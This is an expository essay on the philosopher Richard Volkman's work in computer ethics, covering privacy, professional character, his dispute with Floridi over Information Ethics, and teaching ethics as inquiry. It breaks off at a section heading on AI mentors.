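# Richard Volkman: from computer ethics to AI mentors

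## Education, the post in New Haven and the university's computer ethics center

Richard Volkman is a professor of philosophy at Southern Connecticut State University in New Haven. Most of his published work is on computer ethics, the study of the moral questions raised by computers and by the work of building them. He has written about privacy, the role of character in computing and how to teach computer ethics. In 2023 he and Katleen Gabriels, a moral philosopher at Maastricht University in the Netherlands, proposed "AI mentors", chatbots that each argue from one moral tradition and leave the decision to the user.

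PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists Volkman's specialties as computer ethics, virtue ethics, political theory, and "moral naturalism and non-naturalism", the dispute over whether moral facts are part of the natural world. The *Philosophy* entry in Southern Connecticut State University's 2017–18 catalog gives his rank as professor, as does the department's current staff list, *Faculty*. Neither gives the year of his appointment. The department's applied courses include Computer Ethics, according to the university's *Department of Philosophy Programs*, which does not list who teaches each course.

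### The dissertation

Volkman received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1998 with a dissertation called *Why Be Moral? The Ethical Individualist Response to Alienation From Morality*. Someone who asks "Why be moral?" may know what morality demands and still want to know why it should matter to her. Suppose a contractor can bill a client for hours she never worked and is certain that nobody will find out. She agrees that overbilling is wrong but asks why she should care. Appealing to her reputation fails, since her reputation is safe, and telling her that she has a duty to be honest only repeats what she has already granted. The alienation in the title is presumably this condition of recognizing the demands of morality but finding nothing of oneself in them.

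In his abstract on PhilPeople, Volkman argues that many contemporary ethical theories cannot deal adequately with the question. He holds that being true to oneself matters morally in itself, and that a person's honest idea of the best person they can be is enough to create moral duties. On this account, if the contractor honestly asks herself who she is trying to be, and the answer is not someone who cheats, the false invoice violates a standard she already holds.

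To get from one person's ideal to a morality that also covers other people, Volkman uses the principle of universalizability, which holds that if a consideration justifies me in acting a certain way, it justifies anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances. Philosophers usually associate the principle with Kant, who sought its basis in reason alone. Volkman proposes to ground it on "classical egoist foundations", meaning the agent's own good. "Egoist" probably has its ancient sense here, in which a good life for me includes being an excellent person, rather than meaning selfish. He hopes to defend morality "without metaphysical extravagance", which would seem to rule out both a divine legislator and moral facts that exist independently of nature.

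The argument depends heavily on the word "honest". A gangster may sincerely believe that the best man he can be is a feared one. Either honest reflection would rid him of that belief, which is a large claim about what reflection can do, or his duties differ from the contractor's. The step to universalizability also faces a familiar objection. If I have reason to pursue my good, then by parity you have reason to pursue yours, but it does not yet follow that I owe you anything. An individualist can answer by including regard for others in the ideal of an excellent person, which is roughly what virtue ethicists do and what Volkman moved toward in his later writing. By 2010 he was defending a virtue ethics that he described as particularist and relativist against a rival with universalist commitments, so he seems to have changed his view of universal principles, or at least the terms he used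 to describe it.

### Computer ethics and the theories it draws on

In January 1982 the *Dallas Morning News* published *A Discipline in its Infancy*, an introduction to computer ethics by the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, later Volkman's colleague in New Haven. Bynum (1982) asked readers to imagine that a famous rock star has just died. A novelty company's computer gathers the names, addresses, purchasing histories and financial backgrounds of people who bought the star's records or went to the concerts. Within 48 hours it telephones grieving fans, plays them the most emotional songs and sells them T-shirts and posters. Within a week it has reached more than a million of them. Is this an efficient business venture, or does it exploit people in a weak moment? Did the company invade their privacy by compiling the files?

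Bynum later wrote the field's history in *Computer and Information Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He traces the field's substance to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics in the 1940s, and its name to Walter Maner. Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in 1976 when he noticed that cases changed once computers were involved. He defined the new field as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". His colleague Deborah Johnson disagreed with "created" because she thought computers only gave old moral problems a new twist. In 1985 James Moor proposed a reason why there are so many such problems. People can make a computer carry out any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical operations, so computers let them do things that nobody could do before and that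 nobody has yet made rules for. Moor called this lack of rules a "policy vacuum", and the novelty company operates in one. In 1991 Donald Gotterbarn argued that the field should focus mainly on the working decisions of the people who design and develop computer systems.

Information ethics is a wider field than computer ethics, covering every technology for storing and passing on information, including books, newspapers and libraries. A librarian deciding whether to show the police a reader's borrowing record faces a question in information ethics, whether the record is on a card or a disk. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the same name to his theory that everything that exists, described as information, has some intrinsic moral worth. Volkman's 2010 essay criticized this theory, which is written with capital letters, as Information Ethics, to distinguish it from the field.

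Three traditional ethical theories offer different ways to assess Bynum's novelty company. A utilitarian judges the sales campaign by its results for everyone's welfare, weighing the company's profit and the pleasure of fans who wanted a keepsake against the distress of the others. A deontologist, who holds that some duties bind us whatever the results, asks whether the company had any right to assemble those files without consent, however many customers it pleased. Volkman explains in *Computer Ethics Beyond Mere Compliance* (2015) that in virtue ethics, judgments about a person's character come before judgments about what she does or how things turn out. A virtue ethicist therefore asks what sort of person sets a machine to phone mourners, and what a decent and perceptive manager would have noticed before giving the order.

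The theories may well reach the same verdicts, but they differ in the order of explanation, which has practical effects. Moor, for example, combined the first two into a procedure of rejecting any computing policy that every rational, impartial person would call unjust, then choosing among the rest by their consequences. An official could readily apply that test to the novelty company. Virtue ethics has no comparable procedure, and critics often complain that it offers little guidance to a person with a deadline. Its defenders reply that somebody must first notice that a policy needs testing, and that no procedure can do this for them.

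### The Research Center on Computing & Society

The Research Center on Computing & Society opened at Southern Connecticut State University in 1987, before Volkman finished his doctorate, and Bynum directed it. According to its *Who We Are*, the center is committed to building up computer ethics as a scholarly field and encouraging people to use computers ethically. Much of its program concerned teaching. It planned to create university courses, run workshops for faculty from other colleges, and publish video programs and model curriculum materials as well as books and proceedings. It also planned to bring scholars together with public policy makers and to support research through grants, fellowships and internships.

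Its largest early event was the National Conference on Computing and Values, which Bynum and Maner organized with money from the National Science Foundation. In August 1991, by Bynum's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 400 people came to the New Haven campus from 32 American states and seven other countries. The organizers had sought out computer scientists and philosophers, but also lawyers, journalists, psychologists and business people. The program of Bynum and Maner's conference had six tracks:

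- how to teach students about computing and human values
- privacy and confidential data
- security and computer crime
- who owns software and other intellectual property
- fair access to computers
- policy for computing on campus

Each track had one main address, three to five commentaries, small working groups and a set of readings. Over the next two years, hundreds of colleges and universities received monographs, video programs and a bibliography that came out of the conference. These materials may have mattered more than the conference itself, because the field had few trained teachers.

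The conference also had a philosophical slant. Its tracks were organized around things people value, such as privacy, property and security, and how computing affects them. Bynum calls this the "human-values approach" and finds it already in Wiener, who worried about robotic factories because he wanted to protect workers' livelihoods.

The ETHICOMP conference series, where Volkman later spoke regularly about the purpose of the field, began four years later. In 1995 Bynum and Simon Rogerson of De Montfort University in England created a second institute, the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, and organized ETHICOMP95, the first computer ethics conference in Europe. Participants came from 14 countries. Further meetings followed about every 18 months, in Spain, Japan, Argentina and elsewhere. Bynum connected the New Haven center to ETHICOMP, as he directed the center and co-founded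 the conference series. He is also the source for this history, so he had a stake in his judgment that ETHICOMP was a key factor in giving Europe a "critical mass" of scholars. His involvement is less of a concern for the dates and attendance figures.

The university now has a Research Center on Values in Emerging Science and Technology (RC-VEST), which was holding events by September 2018. RC-VEST's *Mission Statement* lists computer ethics as one subject among several, alongside the information revolution, nanotechnology, genetic engineering and medical breakthroughs, and presents the center as part of an effort to strengthen the university's science and engineering teaching. It does not mention the older Research Center on Computing & Society. But RC-VEST's *Who We Are* repeats the older center's statement of aims word for word, with the new name underneath and a telephone number for the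 director that the department's staff list gives as Bynum's. RC-VEST looks like the older center's successor, with a new name and wider duties, though neither statement states this outright. Southern Connecticut State University's *The Research Center on Values in Emerging Science and Technology* names the current director as Sarah Roe, a philosopher who appears with Bynum and Volkman in the 2017–18 catalog.

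### Volkman, the center and Bynum

Volkman's documented ties to the center are modest. Its website carries an item under his name, Volkman's *Mind & Technology* (2018), which a colleague posted in the computer ethics section on August 31 of that year. He was also the contact for a lecture by Gabriels, who would become his co-author. The announcement, RC-VEST's *Rules for Robots*, describes a talk on which decisions people should delegate to machines and which they should keep, and on how, and from "whom", self-learning systems learn. Maastricht University's *Rules for robots. Ethics & AI* (2019) places the talk at RC-VEST on December 5, 2019. The two philosophers were therefore in touch about moral decisions and machines more than three years before their joint paper appeared. None of this shows that Volkman held an office in the center. RC-VEST describes its members as faculty from the university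 and other Connecticut institutions but does not list them, and a shared department does not make him a member.

Volkman's connection with Bynum is easier to establish. They were colleagues in a philosophy department of twelve in 2017–18 and belonged to the same conference community. Volkman wrote his 2015 paper for ETHICOMP's twentieth anniversary, as Bynum and Rogerson were handing the conference series over to a new generation, and he refers to its participants as "we". The paper appeared in a journal that Rogerson had co-founded in 2003. The same journal had published a 2006 article in which Volkman argued that globalization will not make the world's cultures alike. Another colleague, Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska, had predicted at ETHICOMP95 that computer ethics would grow into a single global ethic. The two positions are compatible, since common rules can leave room for many ways of life,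 but they clearly differ in emphasis.

Bynum set out his own ethical theory, "flourishing ethics", in 2006. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he describes it as a combination of ideas from Aristotle, Wiener, Moor and Floridi. Wiener had argued that humans are by nature information-processing organisms, and that the purpose of a human life is to flourish as one. Because talents differ, people can do this in indefinitely many ways, for example as nurses, diplomats or musicians, provided that society leaves them free to develop and compels them no more than it must. Bynum's theory has a human-centered part, which covers people's actions, values and characters, and a general part, which extends moral concern to every physical entity and shows Floridi's influence most clearly.

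Volkman's own position is close to the human-centered part. He too thinks of ethics as a matter of living excellently, and he draws on Aristotle. The general part has trouble meeting a standard he set in the 2015 paper: computer ethics has to appeal to what its audience already cares about, because people cannot simply decide to care about something new. Most programmers and students care how their lives go and whether they are good at their work. Few care about the flourishing of a database for its own sake, so an argument that starts there will probably not move most audiences. This doubt is about whether the theory motivates people, and the theory could still be true. Volkman also allows that an approach that fails with one audience may suit another.

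## Privacy, professional character and the dispute with Floridi, 1998–2010

The earliest paper that PhilPeople lists after Volkman's dissertation is about privacy. Philosophers had mostly defined privacy in one of two ways. On a control theory, people have privacy to the extent that they decide who gets access to them and to information about them. Moore (2007), in *Toward Informational Privacy Rights*, for example, defines it as control over access to locations and information. On a restricted access theory, people have privacy to the extent that others cannot get this access, regardless of who prevents it. The control theory has trouble with a woman who publishes her diary, because she has exercised complete control over it, yet its contents are no longer private. A miner trapped underground is a problem for the restricted access theory, because he is out of everyone's reach, but few people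 would say he has privacy.

Volkman (2003), in *Privacy as life, liberty, property*, derives privacy from the natural rights to life, liberty and property, which John Locke thought people hold before any government grants them. He argues that these rights adequately cover the concerns usually discussed as privacy. For example, a burglar who reads my letters has trespassed on my property, and someone who sells a woman's address to her stalker endangers her life. The account also resolves the cases of the diary and the miner, since the woman in the diary case gave away something that was hers to give, and nobody violates the miner's rights by failing to observe him. Volkman concludes that his account has the advantages of both rival theories without their difficulties.

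Accounts of this kind face an old objection. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published the article that set American privacy law on its present course. According to *Dissolving the Inkblot*, an essay that also takes a Lockean approach, they rejected the older view based on property and contract because it could not stop newspaper gossip columnists. A columnist who prints what a guest noticed at dinner has stolen nothing. Purchase records, like those in Bynum's story of the novelty company, raise a similar problem. The shop took part in the sale as much as the customer did, so it is not obvious that she alone owns the fact that it happened. A Lockean can point to a promise of confidentiality if the shop made one. Otherwise he has to accept that some intrusions violate no rights, though he can still call the columnist malicious and the company callous.

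Volkman returned to the theory in a 2010 paper on markets in bodily material. He argued that a right to privacy derived in this way does not permit restrictions on the trade but requires conventions that keep the market robust and just. He had based his 2006 article on globalization, *Dynamic traditions*, on the relation between markets and cultural evolution.

### The good computer professional

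Volkman's main early work on character is a conference talk that later became a book chapter. The abstract, *Being a good computer professional*, is undated, but in it he calls the telecom scandals recent, and WorldCom collapsed in 2002. The newest work he cites in the full text is from 2003, so he probably wrote it in 2003 or 2004. The chapter appeared in Weckert and Lucas (2013), *Professionalism in the Information and Communication Technology Industry*.

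Volkman begins with Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, and asks why codes and company policies failed to prevent conduct that looks plainly wrong in hindsight. Some of those involved were corrupt, but he thinks the usual styles of moral reasoning were also at fault. A utilitarian manager has to forecast the results of a decision and rank them by some standard. During the boom, many people believed in a "new economy" to which the old standards no longer applied, so a manager could convince himself of almost any forecast. Relying on rules was little better. Nearly everyone grants that some lies are permissible, so a manager could easily decide that creative accounting was not lying, or was a permissible lie, especially while the share price was rising. People who see ethics as a limit on what they want to do also have a motive to look for loopholes.

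In his abstract, Volkman had claimed that utilitarians and deontologists both depend on evaluating outcomes, which is hard to defend in the case of deontologists. The chapter has a better argument, that rules become uncertain in their own way once nobody is sure which ones still apply.

He thinks computing is permanently in this condition and a written code does not cure it. The field's two main professional societies jointly produced the software engineers' code of 1999. Its drafters warn in the text that it is not an algorithm, and they ask engineers to act in its spirit. Volkman asks where this spirit comes from and borrows an answer from the philosopher Michael Davis, who describes a professional code as a convention among people who cooperate to serve a shared ideal. If Davis is right, the ideal matters more than the wording, and an engineer can go back to what the profession is for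 when a clause fails.

Volkman looks for computing's ideal among enthusiasts, whom he calls geeks. Students arrive with their enthusiasms, he reasons, and an argument built on the values of mature professionals would persuade only people who already share them. His evidence is informal and comes from gadget reviews, arguments on the technology site Slashdot, where people expect links to sources and distrust appeals to authority, and a school friend who for weeks carried a pocketful of small switches because he loved the way they clicked. From this he infers that geeks love elegant solutions, habitually demand reasons and believe in technological progress. He thinks these traits together let a person see her life as a quest, an idea he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

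Volkman derives the virtues from what the quest requires. In his account, a virtue is a trait that is good for the person who has it, and it usually consists in the right amount of concern for some good. Too much concern for truth-telling makes a programmer a stickler, and too little makes her a liar. Someone committed to technological progress has reason to be honest, because announcing a nonexistent product to scare off a competitor keeps the better technology from winning. She needs courage to walk away from a badly secured database of medical records. She also needs integrity, or steadiness in her defining commitments, and the good judgment to tell which projects serve the goal. Since technology depends on the people who use it, she has reason to care about them too.

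This makes ethics part of the job, which may interest programmers more than a list of duties would. But it sometimes gives the wrong reason for acting well. Volkman objects to the insecure database because harm to the public will make people fear similar projects, whereas most of us would first mention the harm to the patients. If covering up the leak protected the technology's reputation better than admitting it, devotion to progress alone would seem to favor the cover-up. Volkman could reply that integrity and honesty rule this out, but he derives both from the same devotion.

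The approach also does not fully escape the uncertainty that Volkman holds against its rivals. He says good judgment includes the ability to foresee whether a project will advance or undermine progress, which is a forecast of outcomes. He answers by defining good judgment by its method, careful reasoning open to criticism from colleagues, so that a lucky guess does not count. But a utilitarian could say much the same about careful forecasting. Volkman's approach does change the motive, because a manager who wants to be honest has less use for a loophole than one who wants to satisfy an auditor.

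### Cheating at cards and policy vacuums

Gotterbarn, who focused on the decisions of working professionals, doubted that character was the right subject for computer ethics. At an ETHICOMP meeting he suggested that a good computer professional could cheat at cards. He argued that computer ethics covers only part of ethics, so a theory about the whole person distracts students with matters unrelated to computing.

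In *The Good Computer Professional Does Not Cheat at Cards*, Volkman places this remark at "the last Ethicomp" and takes up the phrase from his earlier title. The next conference usually followed within two years, so the reply probably dates from around 2005. He grants that such a person is logically possible, but thinks a good professional is highly unlikely to cheat and must be acting out of character if she does. He is less interested in what she does at the card table than in why she does it and what sort of person it makes her. In his view, good character does not guarantee good conduct, but it can be the best predictor available when rules keep going out of date.

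Volkman's reply only partly succeeds. If cheating by a good professional is out of character by definition, no case of it could ever be evidence against him. His substantive claim is that honesty carries over from one part of life to another, and Gotterbarn's example succeeds if and only if that claim is false. A programmer might report every bug to her clients and still cheat at cards. Psychologists would have to establish how common such people are, and Volkman offers no data.

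Volkman's criticism of Moor's policy vacuums is stronger. Moor thought these gaps in the rules come with conceptual vacuums, because computing changes the institutions and activities that our moral concepts describe. Gotterbarn had objected that if the problems were so new, we would have no means of solving them. Volkman goes further and asks how we could even recognize them as ethical problems. He argues that this difficulty counts against both men, because both still think in terms of policy, and policy needs stable concepts. He thinks people in a changing field need to be able to see what a situation calls for when no rule fits, and he compares them to improvisers.

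The comparison also fits his view of computing as a dynamic tradition, the phrase he used for cultures in 2006. A musician who only follows a formula does not play well, and a programmer whose job is to find new solutions cannot do it by obeying rules. Gotterbarn had criticized computing people's puzzle-solving habits for leaving users out. Volkman would rather redirect those habits toward ethical problems than eliminate them.

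A new programmer probably does better with a firm rule against copying customer data to a laptop than with advice to see rightly. Volkman's argument shows that rules are not enough, which Gotterbarn could accept, since he advocated following the spirit of a code of ethics. It does not show that teachers should always put rules second. By 2015 Volkman was endorsing both Moor's and Gotterbarn's approaches, each for its own purposes.

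### Floridi's principle of ontological equality

Floridi complained instead that computer ethics lacked a theory of its own. In *Information ethics*, Floridi (1999) remarked that most philosophers treated it like "Carpentry Ethics", a practical subject beneath their notice. He wanted to give it a foundation that started from what people act upon, which he called the patient, rather than from the agent. He classified virtue ethics as centered on the agent, usually the individual human being.

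The theory depends on what Floridi calls levels of abstraction. At one level Mary is a particular woman, at a higher one an animal, and at a still higher one a physical body. Each step up drops some details and covers more things. At the informational level Mary is a bundle of data and the ways she can act and react. Floridi explains this with a chess pawn in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*. A cork can replace a missing wooden piece because the real pawn consists of its color, its position and the rules for its moves.

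Floridi then asks at which level moral worth ends. Kant located it in rational beings, but we still owe Mary some respect if an injury destroys her reason. That might suggest her worth lies in being alive, but Floridi argues that people also respect some lifeless things for their own sake, and that drawing the line at life is as arbitrary as drawing it at reason. He sees no good place to stop before the lowest level, where everything that exists counts as an information object.

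The result is the principle of ontological equality, under which every information object, simply because it is one, has an equal minimal claim to persist and flourish in its own way, though other considerations can override this claim. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, sets out the duties Floridi attaches to it: to avoid causing entropy, by which Floridi means the damage or impoverishment of information objects; to prevent and remove it; and to help these objects and their whole environment, the infosphere, flourish.

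Brey rejects the last step of the argument. We may respect a rock or a monument because of what it means to other people, but that does not give it worth of its own. Even if some lifeless things had such worth, it would not follow that everything does. He also complains that the theory puts a human being on a level with a vat of toxic waste. Floridi can answer that the vat's claim is easy to override, but then the considerations that override it determine what to do, and Brey points out that they come from outside Information Ethics. Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, similarly finds the theory's practical implications mostly unclear.

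### Volkman's argument and Floridi's reply

Volkman (2010), in *Why information ethics must begin with virtue ethics*, goes after something more basic, the idea that a principle can bind people while belonging to nobody's point of view. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any judgment that a thing is flourishing or deserves protection is somebody's judgment, and she makes it with her own purposes and attachments.
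2. Such a judgment can give a person a reason to act only if it connects with something in the perspective she already has.
3. Floridi offers ontological equality as an impartial and universal foundation, which is supposed to hold whatever anyone's perspective happens to be.
4. So either the principle expresses commitments that we already have, or it has no rational or ethical force for us.

Volkman thinks information ethics has to begin with virtue ethics, because a person's respect for things comes before the principle that describes it. A museum conservator may well feel that a cracked bowl has a claim on her. Volkman can accept this, but he explains it by the kind of person she has become through years of work with such things. A developer who has never felt anything similar does not gain a reason to spare the bowl by learning that it is an information object. Volkman adds that people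 can widen their concerns, since a person's own success depends on making others part of who she is.

The argument depends on its second step, which Kantians deny because they think reason alone can show a person that she must act, whatever she cared about beforehand. Someone who agrees with them can accept the first step, that every judgment has an author, and still hold that some judgments bind everyone, just as a proof in geometry has an author and is still valid for everyone.

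Floridi replied in *The Philosophy of Information* (2010), published in the same special issue of *Metaphilosophy*, and was plainly annoyed. He calls the view from nowhere a straw man. He says Information Ethics always works at a stated level of abstraction, chosen for a purpose, and leaves room for many points of view. He refers readers who want an informed discussion to the essay in the same issue by Bynum, Volkman's colleague. He agrees that we must start where we are, since there is nowhere else to start, but says the interesting question is whether we should stay there. Volkman's way of widening concern, by taking others into oneself, also looks to him like a kind of colonialism. Some people, he says, do not want to be included and ask only for respect as outsiders. He cites the verse in Luke about compelling guests to come in, which he says Augustine favored and which provided a justification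 for the Crusades.

They also disagreed about Floridi's example of a boy who amuses himself by smashing the windscreens of cars in a junkyard. Floridi argued that a virtue ethicist struggles to object to this, since one afternoon of harmless fun need not spoil anyone's character. Volkman wanted to know more, such as whether the boy was practicing his throw and what else he could have been doing. Floridi thought this missed the purpose of a thought experiment, which is to leave such details out. For Volkman, moral judgments are about those details.

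The straw man charge is only half right. If someone has to choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, Volkman can ask whose purpose it is and why a person who does not share it should care, and Floridi does not answer that. But the worry about outsiders is serious. When two people start from opposed commitments and neither wants to welcome the other, Volkman needs something besides character to settle how they should treat each other. His natural rights would be an obvious candidate, since they protect a stranger's life and property without requiring anyone to love her. But natural rights look like the kind of universal standard that he criticizes Floridi for assuming.

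Floridi returned to the question of motivation in his 2013 book *The Ethics of Information*. He wrote that his arguments were not meant for the teenager who asks "why should I do it?" but addressed the "more mature and difficult question" of what would be the right thing to do. Volkman had written his dissertation on the teenager's question, and in his 2015 paper he doubts that there is a best course of action irrespective of anyone's motives. He cites Bernard Williams, who argued that a consideration gives a person a reason only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from motives they already have.

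He is more cautious than in 2010, however. He quotes Christine Korsgaard's remark that this requirement does not refute ethical theories but makes "a psychological demand on them", and he allows that Information Ethics deserves a hearing among philosophers. He claims more firmly that it will fail to move most programmers and users. But Korsgaard holds that a reason must be able to move a rational person, and people are not always rational, so a theory may have given them a reason even if it does not move them.

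### The committed con artist

If reasons depend on what a person already cares about, Volkman may have nothing to say to someone who cares about the wrong things, such as a man who swindles pensioners for a living, has thought about his life and would not change it. In the abstract of his talk on professionals, Volkman confidently claims that the executives in the telecom scandals had reason to behave better if they saw themselves as businesspeople, and that if they saw themselves as con artists, the virtues gave them reason to become businesspeople instead. In his chapter in Weckert and Lucas's collection, he asks how a con artist could conceive of his life as a quest, but sets the question aside as beyond the essay's scope.

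The chapter contains some material for an answer. In it, Volkman argues that vandals who break into computers with other people's tools live as parasites, since their purely destructive aim has meaning only because others build things. The swindler is also a parasite, but his aims need not be destructive, and nothing in the idea of a quest excludes him. He may want money and the admiration of other swindlers, and he may take the same pleasure in an elegant scheme that Volkman's friend took in a well-made switch.

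Volkman's remark about friendship is more promising. He argues that a dishonest person can never be a good friend, even if he seems honest, so a swindler who wants real friends has a reason of his own to change. This again depends on whether he can lie to pensioners all day and be honest with his friends in the evening, the question Gotterbarn raised with the card game. The argument also gives no reason to change to a swindler who does not want friends.

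Volkman can reply, as he does in the abstract, that a con artist's life is very unlikely to be a good life for a human being, and Aristotle would agree. But this reply appeals to what is good for humans in general, whatever a particular person is committed to. That is hard to combine with the claim that the value of good character comes from the agent's own commitments, so Volkman would have to give up some of his relativism to make this reply.

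On his own account of reasons, Volkman cannot claim that every con artist has a reason to become a businessman. He can still call the swindler dishonest, warn people about him and support sending him to prison. Williams similarly allowed that we may call a man cruel for mistreating his wife even if nothing in the man's motives gives him a reason to stop.

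## Teaching ethics as inquiry, 2011–2015

Most people who build or use computers already want to act decently. The practical difficulty is getting them to notice when something is at stake and to act on it when nobody is watching. Volkman worked on this problem between 2011 and 2015, focusing first on ordinary social media users and then on students and professionals.

### Lurking

In *Lurking*, an abstract for the 2011 ETHICOMP meeting, Volkman considers people who read what others post on sites like Facebook without posting anything or showing that they were there. Earlier writers had asked whether researchers may lurk in a community they study, or whether lurkers on collaborative sites such as Wikipedia are free riders. The free-rider complaint makes little sense on Facebook, where people post partly to be read. Someone who announces a new job, for example, wants people to see the news,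 and most of them will not reply.

Lurking can still reflect badly on the lurker. Suppose a woman reads her former husband's public page every night, which the site's rules allow. She may want to see how someone she still likes is doing, or she may be keeping a grudge alive, and no privacy setting could allow one and block the other. Volkman thinks that whether her lurking reflects badly on her depends on so many details of the people involved that only a novel could include them all.

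He calls ethics that gives weight to such details "personalist", and names Aristotle, Emerson and Nietzsche as examples. "Impersonalist" ethics looks for impartial standards. His examples are consequentialism, Kant and, more surprisingly, Locke's natural rights, on which he had based his own theory of privacy in 2003. The two positions are compatible if rights apply to burglary and hacking and character applies to the rest, and he does say that impersonalist terms are adequate for hacking and breach of contract. But if a lurker wants to know whether to stop, he only advises her to examine herself.

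### What enforcement misses

By Volkman's account, Simon Rogerson opened ETHICOMP 2014 in Paris by warning that computer ethics could drift into academic puzzles, science fiction and whatever topics attracted grants. Rogerson wanted the field to change how people design and build systems, and he asked for "genuine sensitivity" to ethical concerns in place of "mere compliance". In his 2015 essay, Volkman tries to work out what that contrast requires.

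Mere compliance means doing what a rule or authority demands without caring about the reason for it. In the published version of the essay, Volkman compares two groups of officials. One cares nothing for privacy but fears punishment and follows the letter of the law. The other cares about privacy just as citizens do. He expects people to feel safer with the second group, and concludes that even someone who judges only by results should want more than compliance, because motives have results too. Most citizens would probably prefer officials who care about privacy and are also bound by law, an option the comparison leaves out. Officials who care about privacy may also care about catching criminals, and a rule is useful when the second concern outweighs the first. Volkman can accept this, since he claims only that compliance is not enough.

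He argues that rules fall short because somebody has to detect violations. A manager can easily check that a programmer ran the required tests. Checking that she ran them well is much harder, and nobody can check that she did her best. Inspectors therefore come to ask only for what they can see, and the people they inspect do just enough to pass.

Volkman thinks markets do somewhat better, because a seller can earn more by exceeding the minimum. If customers care about ethical conduct, firms may compete to improve their reputations. But customers reward only what they can see, and a firm often only has to match rivals that charge the same price. A patient cannot tell how safely her hospital's software stores her records, and what she hears about it may come from the vendor's publicity department. In a fast-moving industry, firms may also come and go before anyone knows what their reputations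 are worth. So the public has to rely on professionals' own concern for doing good work, which the market does not reliably produce, at least in the short term.

Outside audits, whistleblower protections and laws that force companies to disclose data breaches expose some lapses that would otherwise stay hidden. But auditors are professionals too, and their diligence is just as hard to check, as it was with Arthur Andersen, which audited both Enron and WorldCom.

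### Integrity and obedience

A virtue ethicist would see a problem with compliance even if inspectors caught every lapse. Volkman thinks that integrity, the steadiness he had earlier asked of programmers, makes a person's life coherent. He calls someone who does whatever an authority tells her, just because it told her, "a mere utensil", since she has no settled character apart from her obedience.

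Volkman makes exceptions for small matters such as traffic laws, and for authorities a person has accepted by her own judgment. A nurse who follows a hospital protocol because she trusts the people who wrote it can act with full integrity. The second exception may be too broad, since an accountant who books a false entry because she trusts her boss could also say that she accepted his authority. Volkman would presumably answer that real acceptance has limits, and that a person of integrity would question an order that looked wrong.

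### Caring and having a reason

If ethics requires people to care, someone has to bring them to care, and the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people cannot do this just by deciding to. Caring has to last, and it involves feelings and habits of attention that a decision cannot guarantee. A programmer may resolve to care about blind users and later find that she does not. Her employer cannot order her to care either, only to meet an accessibility standard.

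Frankfurt treated the question of what to care about as separate from ethics, which he took to concern right and wrong in our relations with others. Volkman calls this a "grievous error" and argues against it with one of Frankfurt's own cases, in which a mother does everything she owes her children but does not care about them. People would criticize her even though she has neglected no duty, so in Volkman's view ethics must cover what people care about as well as what they owe.

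Volkman thinks ethics can be taught even if, as Frankfurt argues, people do not choose what they care about. People do not choose their beliefs either, but they often change one another's minds by pointing to evidence. He thinks caring is similarly a response to something a person notices. A teacher can therefore encourage it by asking questions that direct students' attention, without knowing in advance which questions will work. A student who has never thought about accessibility may start to care after watching a blind classmate struggle with a form she designed.

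The comparison with perception is helpful, but I would not lean on it as hard as he does.

Moral responses vary more than perceptions do, since people who watch the same documentary about a slaughterhouse come away caring about different things, whereas nearly everyone who looks at a table sees a table. Volkman relies on "normal, healthy individuals" responding alike, and says that confidence in the method should match our confidence that there are moral facts which "provoke responses in creatures like us". This seems to conflict with his defence of relativism in 2010. The two positions are compatible if the moral facts are about human beings and what creatures with our needs and attachments come to value, but he does not say this explicitly.

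The same essay connects caring with Williams's view of reasons. Williams had illustrated the view with Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argued that unless Owen could reason soundly from his own motives to enlisting, his family is just pressuring him.

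Williams allowed that people can have reasons to do things they don't feel like doing, because deliberation can correct false beliefs and bring neglected consequences to mind. A developer who wants her users to trust her has a reason to fix a leak in her app even before she learns about it. Korsgaard accepted the link between reasons and motivation but denied that it makes reasons depend on desires. If Kant was right that reason alone can motivate us, his theory also meets the requirement that reasons be able to motivate.

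Volkman's advice to teachers requires a much weaker claim than Williams's thesis. Even if a duty binds a student who does not care about it, telling her so will probably not change what she builds. A teacher can therefore accept Kant's account of where duties come from and still start the class where Volkman suggests.

### A formula or an open question

Volkman thinks many computer ethics classes start in the wrong place. He cites Connolly and Fedoruk, who observed at ETHICOMP 2014 that computing faculty tend to list a technology's impacts and then apply a theory such as utilitarianism to them. Volkman compares this to an engineer applying a formula from physics, and says practically no philosopher would teach applied ethics that way.

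An invented example shows the difference. A bus company's app records where each passenger gets on and off, and a manager wants to keep the records forever in case they prove useful. In a class that treats theory as a formula, students fill in a worksheet with a plus for shorter waits, another for the company's income and a minus for the small risk of a leak. The pluses outnumber the minus, so under "utilitarianism" they write "keep the data". Under "deontology" they ask whether passengers consented, note that everyone clicked "accept", and write the same answer. Students can get full marks without considering whether they would want to build the system.

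In a class run as an inquiry, the teacher begins by asking who would pass a year of their bus records around the room. One student says he has nothing to hide. Another points out that the records would show every trip to a clinic. A third, who mostly cares about clean design, says a system should not keep data it does not need, and the teacher asks whether he would tell the manager so. The class turns to theory as the students need it. They discuss consequences when somebody argues that the records would improve the timetable, and consent when somebody says that nobody reads the terms, and they may still disagree at the end.

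Students use their own judgment more in the second class, but the teacher is hardly neutral, since she chose her opening question expecting it to make them uneasy. Volkman objects to making students repeat approved attitudes, but a skilled questioner could steer them to the same attitudes less visibly. He asks teachers to be open about their premises and to accept that some students will disagree with them, though this helps only if the teacher is sincere.

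Some evidence also supports teaching theory step by step. In *The Problem of Teaching Ethical Theory to Computing Undergraduates*, Jagger studied first-year students who used such a method. They found the theories difficult, but those who understood them well also tended to be better at spotting ethical issues. Jagger notes that this may be because perceptive students find theory easier. Volkman himself calls theory essential for structuring a discussion, but objects when it replaces the discussion.

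### A mentor and a gadfly

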